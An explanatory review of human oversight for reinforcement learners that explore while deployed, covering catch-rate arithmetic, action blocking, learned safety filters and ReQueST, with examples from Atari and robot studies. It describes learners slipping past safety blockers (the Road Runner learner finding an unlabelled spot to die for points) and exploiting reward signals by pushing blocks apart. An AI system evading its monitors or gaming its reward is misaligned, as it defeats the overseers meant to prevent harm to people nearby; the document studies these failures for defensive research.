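# Human oversight as a limit on risky exploration by learning systems

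## Why is exploration risky in a system that is already in use?

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software that improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards actions that scored well. To find better actions, it must sometimes try ones whose results are still unknown, which is called exploration. A bad trial in a video game loses a few points, but in a warehouse or a hospital it can injure someone. One common safeguard is a person who watches the system and can step in. How much protection that person gives depends largely on the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous attempts that oversight stops.

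### A robot that learns at work

One example of a learning system is a robot that delivers shelves of goods in a fulfilment centre, a warehouse that ships online orders. The shelves stand in dense blocks, so the robot must clear the ones in front to reach a buried one. At any moment the robot is in some state, which consists of its position, its battery charge, and the positions of the shelves, other robots and people. It picks an action, such as driving forward, lifting a shelf or waiting. The state then changes, partly by chance, and the robot receives a reward, a number its designers chose (say, one point per delivered shelf, minus a little for each second). Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the learner looks for the policy with the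 highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At first the robot does not know which actions work well. The simplest way to find out is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. If the robot makes one decision a second and that probability is 1%, it takes about 36 random actions an hour. Another method is to treat every untried action as excellent until experience corrects the estimate. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that neither method does anything to avoid danger. They added that a more sophisticated method, which follows one untested plan for a long time, could do more harm than random actions would.

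Companies still have reasons to let a robot learn on the job. In *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026) judge tuning in advance impractical because the best way to retrieve a shelf blocked by others changes so much with demand and congestion. In their simulations, an adaptive policy raised throughput by an average of 8.4% when conditions kept changing. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let 16 real two-armed robots keep learning while they restocked groceries, brewed tea and packed shoes, with operators ready to intervene. Four hours of this learning raised the average score on the four longest tasks from 0.79 to 0.91.

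### Poor results and catastrophes

A learning robot might take a needless detour, which is merely poor performance, or drive into a worker, which is unacceptable however much it still has to learn. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one the human overseer deems unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. For example, a car may drive slowly while it learns but may not hit pedestrians. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the word for errors that cannot be repaired. Some errors meet only one of these definitions. A dropped mug stays broken, though few people would mind. A worker's crushed toe may heal, but no warehouse would accept such an injury as part of training. The first definition matters more for oversight because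 the overseer acts on a judgement of what is acceptable.

Irreversible mistakes also undermine the mathematical argument that normally justifies exploration. Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the reward it loses compared with some reference policy. If a mistake loses the learner K points once, the average loss over T steps is K/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. An algorithm can therefore try everything and still have a low average loss, but only if it can always get back to where it was. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that exploration guarantees tend to assume this, and that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. If a mistake traps the learner in a state where it loses one point at every step, the average loss approaches one point as T grows.

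The "Heaven or Hell" problem, which Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use, shows the difficulty in a simple form. A learner faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the learner can't tell which is which. If it picks the first action with probability p, it reaches Heaven with probability p when the first action is the good one, and with probability 1 − p when the second is. One of those two numbers is at most a half, so no strategy can guarantee better than an even chance of reaching Heaven. Adding a third option, such as standing still, lets the learner avoid Hell, but only by giving up Heaven as well.

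Some definitions of success hide catastrophic errors by comparing the learner only with the best it could still do from its current position. A learner permanently stuck in a disastrous state then gets full marks, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues identify three ways to address the problem without hiding it: assume every error is recoverable, give the learner enough knowledge beforehand, or let it get outside help. A large penalty for catastrophes is not one of them. Saunders and colleagues explain that a learner with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one, so the penalty takes effect only after the worker is hurt.

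### Why simulation does not settle it

One way to reduce the risk is to let the robot make its mistakes in a simulator, where a toppled shelf does no harm. Much of modern robotics does this, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that some drone-racing policies trained this way outperformed human champions. The paper also lists ways in which simulators are inaccurate. Most treat a robot's frame as rigid, although real frames bend. Few model the battery, whose voltage drops with load and age, so the motors deliver less force than the policy relies on. Simulated people are simple agents with preset movements. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting such errors, and moving it to a real machine can then endanger anyone nearby. The inaccurate modelling of people is the most serious of these errors for safety, because mistakes do the most harm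 in tasks that involve people.

Even a simulator that was perfect on the day of release would go out of date. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, name four ways the world can change. In the warehouse, for example, the robots' new routes might create new traffic jams, their wheels might wear down, managers might decide that fragile goods now matter more than speed, and a school group might come through on a tour, which nobody had simulated.

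Freezing the policy at release would end deliberate experiments and let people test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures before anyone relies on it. Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen policy either degrades as the world changes or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that a policy that keeps learning is safer. A frozen robot that meets the school party would still take actions whose results nobody knows, and it would learn nothing from them.

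### Methods that need no live overseer

Several families of methods try to keep exploration safe without human supervision, but each needs people to specify something first. Hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, need a complete list of the failures that matter. Constrained reinforcement learning needs a cost function, which assigns a number to harm, and a budget for the total. The budget usually limits the expected total, so it can still allow a rare disaster; stricter versions in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limit the cost at every step. A shield is a program that rules out or replaces risky actions. Pranger and Könighofer's shields need a model of the safety-relevant surroundings, a formal statement of what counts as unsafe and a risk threshold (one of their examples allows a 5% chance of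 reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps). Shields that replace actions also need a fallback. Safe-set methods start from situations that people already know to be safe and work outwards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta and colleagues, 2016) relies on safety varying smoothly, so that the safety of one spot is evidence about the spots next to it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a cautious policy that is safe but mediocre, and falls back on it whenever the predicted cost would exceed the budget. All of these methods can work well where the specification is right, but none helps much with a danger that the specification leaves out.

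### What a live overseer can do

A person supervising the system can judge cases that nobody specified in advance. The most direct way to use that judgment is blocking, in which the person watches each proposed action and stops the dangerous ones before they take effect. In the scheme that Saunders and colleagues tested on Atari games, the learner in state s proposes an action a. If the person judges that action catastrophic in that state, the scheme sends a safe action a* to the environment instead and gives the learner a penalty in place of the usual reward. This teaches the learner to avoid such actions without letting the catastrophe happen.

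A takeover lasts longer, with the person steering the robot for a while and then handing control back. Operators did this in the fleet of Wang and colleagues, and the corrected stretches were added to the same training data as the robots' own attempts. A learner can also start the exchange by querying a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows the right action. Some theorems address how rarely a learner can ask and still stay safe. Under an approval scheme, an action waits until a reviewer accepts it. Nobody can approve every turn of a wheel, so such schemes usually send only some actions to the reviewer and let the rest run.

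In the remaining form of oversight, reviewing updates, people test each new version of the whole policy before it reaches the warehouse floor. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate phase, in which experts in the field where the system will be used decide whether it is ready, needs more training, or is solving the wrong problem.

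These forms of oversight differ in who must notice the danger. A person must notice it to block an action or take over, but queries and escalation depend on the software detecting it first, so no one is alerted to an action that the software wrongly classifies as routine. Amodei and colleagues recognized this problem early and called getting the learner to judge correctly which of its trials are risky a key challenge. Reviewing an update can reveal a bad tendency before it does damage, but only if the tests include a situation that triggers it.

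### The arithmetic of the catch rate

Call an attempt dangerous if it would end in catastrophe unless someone stopped it. If a learner makes N dangerous attempts and oversight stops a share c of them, then

expected catastrophes = N × (1 − c).

If the attempts are independent, the chance that none gets through is c multiplied by itself N times, or cᴺ. For 1,000 attempts:

| Catch rate | Expected catastrophes | Chance of none |
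|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | practically zero |
| 99% | 10 | 0.00004 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If a learner makes 1,000 dangerous attempts, an overseer that catches 99% of them still lets ten catastrophes through on average. To have a 95% chance of no catastrophe, the overseer could miss only about one attempt in 19,500. Reducing the number of dangerous attempts also lowers the risk. With a 99% catch rate, a learner that makes ten dangerous attempts instead of 1,000 has a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe, the same chance as if it made all 1,000 and the overseer's miss rate were a hundred times lower. A method that stops the learner from proposing dangerous actions can therefore reduce the risk as much as a far better overseer would.

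Independence between misses is a strong assumption. An overseer might catch everything on 99 shifts out of 100 and sleep through the other one. With 1,000 dangerous attempts per shift, the catch rate is still 99% and the average is still ten catastrophes a shift, but 99% of shifts have none and the rest have a thousand. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid the assumption by using the chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying these chances together gives the correct overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, whether or not misses cluster.

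Learning can also change the catch rate. A learner that is penalized for each blocked action will tend to stop proposing the actions its overseer reliably blocks. The remaining dangerous attempts are then increasingly ones the overseer tends to miss, so a catch rate measured in the first week may overstate the rate in the tenth. An overseer can also get a high catch rate by blocking everything, which keeps the robot safe but prevents it from learning. The catch rate therefore means little without the share of harmless trials that the overseer also blocks.

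### Four things that have to go right

To catch a dangerous action, a person must see it, recognise the danger, act in time, and have a safe alternative to put in its place. The catch rate is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each taken given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each probability is 99%, the catch rate is about 96%, and about 39 of 1,000 dangerous attempts get through. For a catch rate of 99%, each step has to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

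Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar list from philosophy, psychology and law. They say an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. Intentions are easy to leave out of an engineering diagram, but a supervisor whose bonus depends on throughput may see the danger and still let the robot run. They count staying attentive as part of self-control, and give the example of someone whose mind wanders while watching a fleet of driverless vehicles because so little happens.

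Some tasks move too fast for a person to block dangerous actions in time, and slowing them down may make the learning too slow to be useful. Other catastrophes begin long before they become visible. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a correction just beforehand still prevents it, as when a robot rolling towards a worker brakes. But if a robot has spent ten minutes stacking heavy loads on a weak shelf, the overseer may have no good move left by the time the shelf starts to lean. To step in earlier, the overseer would have to understand the task, not just spot an accident about to happen.

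Stopping the system, which people tend to assume is the safe alternative, may not leave it safe. The EU's AI Act, in the oversight rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that, where appropriate, the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". A warehouse robot that freezes in an empty aisle is in a safe state, but it may not be if it freezes in a busy lane with a raised shelf and three other robots close behind it.

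## Can a person who blocks actions keep a learner from causing any catastrophe?

A person who blocks actions can prevent every catastrophe if the danger is simple and the task is slow enough. Saunders and colleagues tried to train game-playing programs that would never cause a catastrophe, even in the first minutes of learning. They succeeded in two Atari games but failed in a third. They also estimated that the method would need far too much human labour in harder tasks.

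### Pruning actions

Two of these researchers had helped develop the basic idea earlier. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) put a program between the learner and its environment. The learner's actions, and the new states and rewards it receives, all pass through this program, so a person can change any of them. The paper calls the removal of bad actions "action pruning".

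In one example, a learner moves around a grid where reaching the goal gains 1 point and stepping into a lava pit loses 200. If the learner tries to step into the lava, the person blocks the action before it reaches the grid. The learner is then told that it is still on the same square and has lost at least 200 points, but not that a person stepped in. The method works with any learning algorithm because it doesn't require access to the learner's internals. On such a small grid, a program can also store each blocked combination of square and action in a table, and the person can leave once the table is complete.

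The person does not need perfect knowledge of the task. The value of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and then acting as well as possible. Suppose the person can estimate every value to within β points and blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. This rule never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and the highest estimate is at most β too high. An allowed action can be at most 4β worse than the best one, because the rule allows a gap of 2β between their estimates and each estimate can be off by β. For example, a person whose estimates are within 10 points never blocks the best action and never allows one that is more than 40 points worse.

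This covers only one action at a time, and a learner that makes a 40-point mistake at every step loses far more than 40 points in total. It also assumes that the person's errors are small in every situation. A warehouse supervisor may judge detours accurately but not know that someone is kneeling behind a shelf.

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in a simple game of catch, using a program instead of a person to block actions. They counted exceeding a speed limit for the paddle as a catastrophe. After 400,000 actions, an unprotected learner played almost as well as a protected one, but its total score over training was about five times worse because it had to break the limit many times to learn not to.

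### Replacing the person with a blocker

A table is useless for a robot with a camera, because the camera almost never records exactly the same picture twice. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort cases. This classifier, which they call the blocker, does roughly the same job for a game-playing program that automated reviewers now do for software agents.

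At the start of training, a person decides which actions to block, and the software saves each state, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. The blocker, an image-recognition network, then learns to predict the person's decisions from the picture on the screen and the proposed action. Once it does well enough on examples that the researchers kept out of its training, it replaces the person for as long as the learner runs.

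Blocking an action also requires choosing a safe one to replace it. In Pong, the blocker always substituted "up", which moved the paddle away from the danger. In Space Invaders, it kept the learner's movement but removed the shot. No single action is always safe in Road Runner, so the learner had to pick again until the blocker accepted its choice. The blocker always allowed the action it rated least dangerous, so that the learner was never left without an option. This meant that if every action was dangerous, a dangerous one still went through.

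Replacing a learner's actions with bad ones can be worse than not intervening. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes simulated robots that hand control to a recovery program when they leave a safe region. With a poor recovery program, the robots fell about three times as often as they did under a standard learning algorithm, and they earned almost no reward.

### Where to set the threshold

The blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks every action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold catches more dangerous actions but also stops more harmless ones. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the learner can make progress on the task. In their games, learners blocked this way improved faster than learners that received only penalties.

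*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this trade-off in a simulated maze, but does not give the rate of false alarms. A ball rolls towards a goal, and a learned filter acts as the blocker, checking each set of pushes. If the filter expects the ball to hit a wall or a block, it brakes the ball instead. The labels came from the simulator, so they contain no human error.

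| Dangerous actions the filter may miss | Safe actions refused, filter with its own image network | Safe actions refused, filter that shares the planner's network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| 2% | 16.1% | 30.2% |
| 1% | 20.5% | 40.2% |
| 0.2% | 28.0% | 66.8% |

The two filters receive different information. The planner's network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers that help it predict the ball's movement, but this loses the block's position. A safe push and a dangerous one can then look identical to the filter, which has to refuse both or accept both. Mootz and colleagues prove a limit for filters that sort similar situations and actions into cells and make one decision per cell. To catch every dangerous action in the data, such a filter must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a dangerous one. That came to 96–97% of safe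 actions with the planner's network and 44–46% with the separate one. Trained filters can do better, as the table shows, because they can also draw distinctions within a cell.

A filter with a high overall catch rate can also miss many dangerous actions of one kind. At the 2% setting, the filter that shared the planner's network missed 1.8% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but missed 15.3% of those that were dangerous only because of the block. A warehouse blocker could likewise catch 98% of dangerous actions overall and still miss many of the rare ones that involve people.

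Too many false alarms can stop a system from working. Without a filter, 48% of the planner's runs ended in a collision. The filter with its own image network cut this to 7%, and the ball still reached the goal in 72% of runs where a route existed. The other filter also prevented most collisions, but the ball reached the goal in only 39% of runs with a route.

### Three games

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues chose outcomes to treat as catastrophic. The learner was not supposed to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot the barriers that protect it in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner. A person watched the learner for about 4.5 hours with the game slowed down, and then the blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

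Without oversight, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by 98%, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. That is still about 100 deaths per million frames, and these learners train for many millions of frames.

The Pong blocker also protected learners it had not been trained with. The researchers had previously rewarded one of these learners for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker stopped its every attempt. This is good evidence that the blocker had learned the rule and not just the habits of one learner. But the rule was very easy, since the blocker only had to tell whether the paddle was about to go too low.

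### Why penalties alone did not work

It would take much less effort to punish catastrophes heavily and let the learner figure out how to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues tested this too. A person first blocked the learner's catastrophic actions as usual, then the blocking stopped and each catastrophe brought a penalty instead. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could earn in a whole game (in Pong, by 46 points), so causing a catastrophe was never worth it. The penalty could not be that large in Space Invaders, because the software counted every reward or penalty as a single point up or down. The learners never completely stopped causing catastrophes in any of the three games.

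To find out why a learner keeps attempting catastrophes while a blocker protects it, the researchers counted the attempts of a learner playing Pong. It made about 1.2 attempts per 100 episodes while it was still learning and picking its actions partly at random. The rate rose to 7.9 when they made it always choose its top-rated action, and fell to 0.3 when they stopped the learning but kept the randomness. With both switched off, there were no attempts. The main cause was therefore the continued learning. Even after the learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

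This is usually called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it learns in the same set of numbers. Once a learner avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties, and further training on other parts of the game can overwrite what it learned about the zone. It then enters the zone again, is penalized, and relearns to avoid it. In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders applied this to a self-driving car, which would have to run people over from time to time, for as long as training went on, to be reminded that it shouldn't.

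This is why the blocker has to stay in place indefinitely. A clean record does not show that a learning program has become safe, because the clean record is part of what causes the forgetting. A new driver, by contrast, needs less supervision after a year without an accident. Freezing the policy would solve this particular problem, but the robot could then no longer adapt.

Some of the forgetting is avoidable. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) stored the learner's dangerous experiences separately from its safe ones so that the dangerous ones would not get lost among the rest. They credit this with reducing catastrophes even in tasks where the blocking did not work, though it did not eliminate them.

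### How a learner got past the blocker

In the game Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level and can earn more points there than a beginner earns on the second. Learning programs often discover this exploit. Saunders and colleagues hoped that their blocker would prevent it, and an early version did for a long time. But after 16 million frames, the death rate rose sharply until it was almost as high as with no oversight.

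Videos showed that the learner ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker's training data probably contained no picture like this, and it did not prevent the learner's death. The learner tried actions partly at random, one sequence happened to get through, and the extra points made the learner more likely to repeat it. This required no understanding of the blocker. Given enough trials, a learner that gains from a catastrophe will tend to find any gap the blocker has. A good record over the first 15 million frames was therefore no evidence of how the blocker would perform over the next million.

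The researchers next checked the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker and found that some of the human labels were wrong. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker, and the average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. This suggests checking the labels before trying anything else. But correct labels did not stop all the deaths, because the blocker cannot learn about situations that are missing from the data.

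*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) shows the same gap between test and practice. The learner had to cross a small island without stepping into the water. After a person had overseen 1,000 steps, the resulting blocker caught 100% of the dangerous actions in a test on fresh examples, but the learner still ended up in the water 22 times in the training that followed. A second blocker caught 96%, and the learner it protected had 157 catastrophes. The better test result went with fewer catastrophes, but even a perfect score on a modest test did not guarantee that the learner would avoid them.

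Saunders and colleagues proposed bringing the person back whenever the learner reaches an unfamiliar situation, which requires a reliable way to recognise one. In the 2020 interview, Saunders doubted that a full handover would be possible in many fields, because some situations come up only late in training.

### The price of the labels

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person has to spend watching:

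C = (time per label) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

An observation is one state with one proposed action, and a "catastrophe" here is an attempt that the person blocks and labels. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, one in every 166 observations was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough to train the blocker. Collecting them would take 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds of the person's time, or about 4.4 hours.

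Now suppose that the learner has already practised in a similar game and mostly keeps its paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. Once the researchers' own learner had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter about once in every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. This is about 111 days of watching without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

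So the safer the learner is, the more human time it takes to train its blocker. This is awkward because a sensible engineer would only put a robot in a real warehouse if it were already fairly safe, and the person watching it would then see almost no dangerous actions to label.

The problem came up even during the experiment. In Space Invaders, the learner starts on the left of the screen. After a person had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and never had the chance to shoot the other two. The researchers estimated that getting examples of those shots would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the middle or on the right instead. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year, because a learner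 might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms.

Xu and colleagues used the same formula in 2021 and deliberately made their learner more dangerous. They hid the penalties so that it would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon, and sometimes started it right next to one. With simple obstacles and about 0.1 seconds per label, the human part took three to five hours per task. Making the learner more dangerous is sensible in a simulator, but on a real machine each extra example is another dangerous attempt that the person has to catch. If the person catches 99% of them, collecting even Pong's 120 examples leads to 1.2 real catastrophes on average, and the chance of having none is only 30%.

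Guaranteeing a blocker's miss rate takes many more examples. Mootz and colleagues set their threshold by conformal calibration. Suppose this method sets the threshold at the lowest score among 120 dangerous actions that were not used to train the blocker. If the next dangerous action comes from the same source, it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 121, so the chance that it scores lowest and gets through is at most 1 in 121, or about 0.8%. A 95% chance of no catastrophe over 1,000 dangerous attempts requires a miss rate of roughly 1 in 19,500, and guaranteeing that rate by the same method takes at least 19,499 examples. Collecting them would take 30 days of non-stop watching at Pong's rates, or about 49 years with the safer learner.

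Even this guarantee holds only if the next dangerous action comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A learner that keeps changing its behaviour violates that condition, as the Road Runner learner did when it moved to the top of the screen. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left extending them to a planner's own choices for future work.

Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the human effort required. Prakash and colleagues had a learner build a model of its surroundings and plan with it while the person was watching, and a blocker trained on the resulting data did better with the same number of labels. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the person only has to end a run when it becomes unsafe. The method uses these endings to build a warning system guaranteed to flag a chosen share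 of the robot's future errors. Other methods, including *UniIntervene* (2026), let software decide when a robot needs help, though the main problem in UniIntervene's real-robot tasks was slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophe.

### Dangers that begin earlier or move too fast

All the catastrophes in the Atari experiment were locally avoidable, so the overseer did not have to be good at the game. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when catastrophes are not locally avoidable, using two versions of a task in which a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck can stop at once in one version, but in the other it needs at least 13 steps to stop from full speed, so blocking only the final step before a collision does not prevent it. A copy of the 2017 scheme prevented the catastrophes in the quick-stopping version but not in the slow-stopping one.

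Their remedy was to have the software look ahead before each action. It uses a learned model of the surroundings to predict the next several steps, and the blocker checks the predicted states. If one of them looks catastrophic, a planner chooses a different action while there is still time. This brought catastrophes close to zero in both puck tasks. Someone still has to decide how far ahead to look, which requires knowing roughly how early the danger starts.

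Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, let the software work that out. People only label the failures they can see, such as sweets lying on the table. From these labels a classifier learns a margin ℓ(s), which is negative if state s is a failure. The software then computes a second number for each state,

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(next state after a) }.

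This means a state is only as safe as the worse of how it looks now and how it will look later if the robot makes the best possible choices. If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. In a simulation where a robot arm lifts a block from between two others, V turned negative at step 14, as the neighbouring blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

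This suits human judges, since most people can recognise spilled sweets but can rarely say when the spill became inevitable. The protection was far from complete. In the simulation, the share of runs with a toppled block fell from 36% to 20%. When a badly trained policy controlled a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%.

Looking ahead also adds a source of error, since the predicted future may be wrong. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a simulated car on data without right turns, the filter treated situations as hopeless if only a right turn could save the car. That error only makes the filter too cautious. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which the model predicts a good outcome in a situation its training data didn't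 cover and the filter lets the robot go ahead. This can happen even with kinds of failure that the filter has learned to recognise.

A person may also be too slow to block an action. The Atari researchers could slow their games down, but that isn't possible with physical events such as a falling shelf. A person can hold a chatbot's reply for a minute, but Saunders said in the interview that even a self-driving car's safety driver may struggle to notice a fault and react in time. Once trained, a filter can work fast enough, as the one on the robot arm did when it checked 15 actions a second. People can label recordings for training afterwards at their own pace. Nakamura and colleagues did this with 1,300 recorded runs, 150 of which were demonstrations that spilled the sweets. Nobody can collect 150 recordings of a robot crushing a worker, so examples of the worst dangers have to come from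 near misses, simulations or staged accidents with dummies.

Another approach is to give the person more warning. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, drew a simulated car's predicted path on the screen, about one second ahead, and coloured it red if it led to a crash. People could take the controls before the car got into trouble. One second is not much, and the simple predictor the researchers propose for real roads assumes that all other traffic stands still, so it would give no warning of a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

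### Who did the watching

Two of the authors played the overseer in the Atari experiment. They had written the definition of a catastrophe themselves, they wanted the method to work, and they watched a slowed-down game for a few hours. These conditions were probably close to ideal for a human overseer, but some of their labels were still wrong.

Later studies have done little to fill this gap. Mootz and colleagues took their labels from a simulator, and Nakamura and colleagues labelled the robot-arm recordings themselves. Cai and colleagues had people control a driving simulator, but they mainly measured how well the car learned to drive, and they assumed that the person always knows the right correction. The zero catastrophes in Pong were achieved by the person and the blocker together on an easy task, so that result does not measure how often a person catches a rare danger at full speed.

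## How can a learner need less watching?

Watching every action takes a lot of human time, especially when the learner is already fairly safe. Researchers have tried two ways to reduce this time. One is to show people imagined scenes of dangerous behaviour before the learner tries anything. The other is to let the learner work alone and call a person only when it needs help.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

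*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that takes the first approach. The software first learns a world model, a program that predicts what the learner will see after each action. It uses this model to make up short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these labels. The learner then plans inside the world model, choosing the actions that the reward model rates highest, before it starts work in the real environment.

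Random scenes would mostly be uninformative, so ReQueST searches for four kinds of scene to show a person. The first is scenes the reward model is unsure about, measured by how much the outputs of its several networks differ. The second is the scenes the reward model rates highest, which let a person spot bad behaviour that the learner is about to pursue. The third is the lowest-rated scenes, which supply examples of danger. The fourth is scenes that differ most from those already labelled.

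To train a blocker, a person has to wait for the learner to attempt something catastrophic. With ReQueST, the software itself looks for danger, so the human time needed for labeling doesn't depend on how rare such attempts are.

The search can also go too far and produce nonsense. To prevent this, the software looks for the sequence τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how useful the label would be, p(τ) is how likely the sequence is according to the world model, and λ sets how much realism matters. In a car-racing game, the strictest realism worked best. In a simple navigation task the software needed complete freedom, because the danger lay where ordinary behaviour never went.

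In that task, a point moves around a square and has to reach a goal without entering a trap. It starts far from the trap in training but right next to it in the test. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its learner never entered the trap. Learners that got their labels from real training runs had never encountered the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also exposed a mistake early on. The demonstrations had all moved up and to the right, and the reward model wrongly rated continuing past the goal as good. The highest-rated scenes showed this, and the new labels corrected it.

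The test conditions were very favourable. A program that knew the right answers stood in for the human overseer. For the navigation task, the researchers wrote the world model by hand and designed the task to favour imagined scenes. In the racing game, the world model learned from random driving, which is itself unsafe exploration. Reddy and colleagues suggested using safe demonstrations by people instead.

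### What it cost with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, followed that suggestion. Their learner moves through a simulated arena and collects up to three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the learner steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each wandering the arena while trying not to fall, and the world model learned from about 15,000 recordings of their movements. Judging 700 imagined clips took another ten hours, with contractors drawing a curve for each clip to show how well the learner was doing from moment to moment. Simple labels worked badly because only about ten of the first 500 clips showed the learner eating an apple.

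The resulting learner ate two apples per episode on average. A standard reinforcement learner ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced the number of unsafe events in training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the remaining ones were the contractors' mistakes. The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and retrained everything. The new learner was about as safe as the old one, so it could learn to avoid the edge without anyone going over it.

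In another version, the distance between two blocks indicated how much reward the learner was getting, and touching a block counted as unsafe. The standard learner pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode, and collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST produced learners that could do the task, though they touched the blocks more often in the smaller arenas, where the blocks were hard to avoid.

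The 170 hours of labour are far more than the 4.5 hours the Pong blocker needed, but the task is also much harder. A more serious drawback is that people now do the risky exploring. A contractor who falls off a simulated platform loses a few seconds, but the same mistake with a real forklift would be an accident. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent such mistakes and expected incentives for care to reduce them. They also suggested recording people doing work they already do, which adds no new risk. That would suit driving better than helicopter aerobatics, which very few people can do safely.

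The method also depends heavily on the world model. In the imagined clips, apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The world model was too inaccurate for the researchers to certify a learner as safe by running it there and counting its falls. They chose the reward model's settings by how well the learner did in the "real" arena, which they admit would not be possible in a real application. The low number of accidents therefore leaves out some of the trials needed to achieve it.

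Some dangers give no warning that a person could label. A person can label a learner as too close to an edge before it falls, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant it lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that the lesson carries over to porcelain ones. The world model is also unlikely to generate events that are absent from its recordings. If no child runs into the aisle in those recordings, people will probably not get to judge a scene in which one does.

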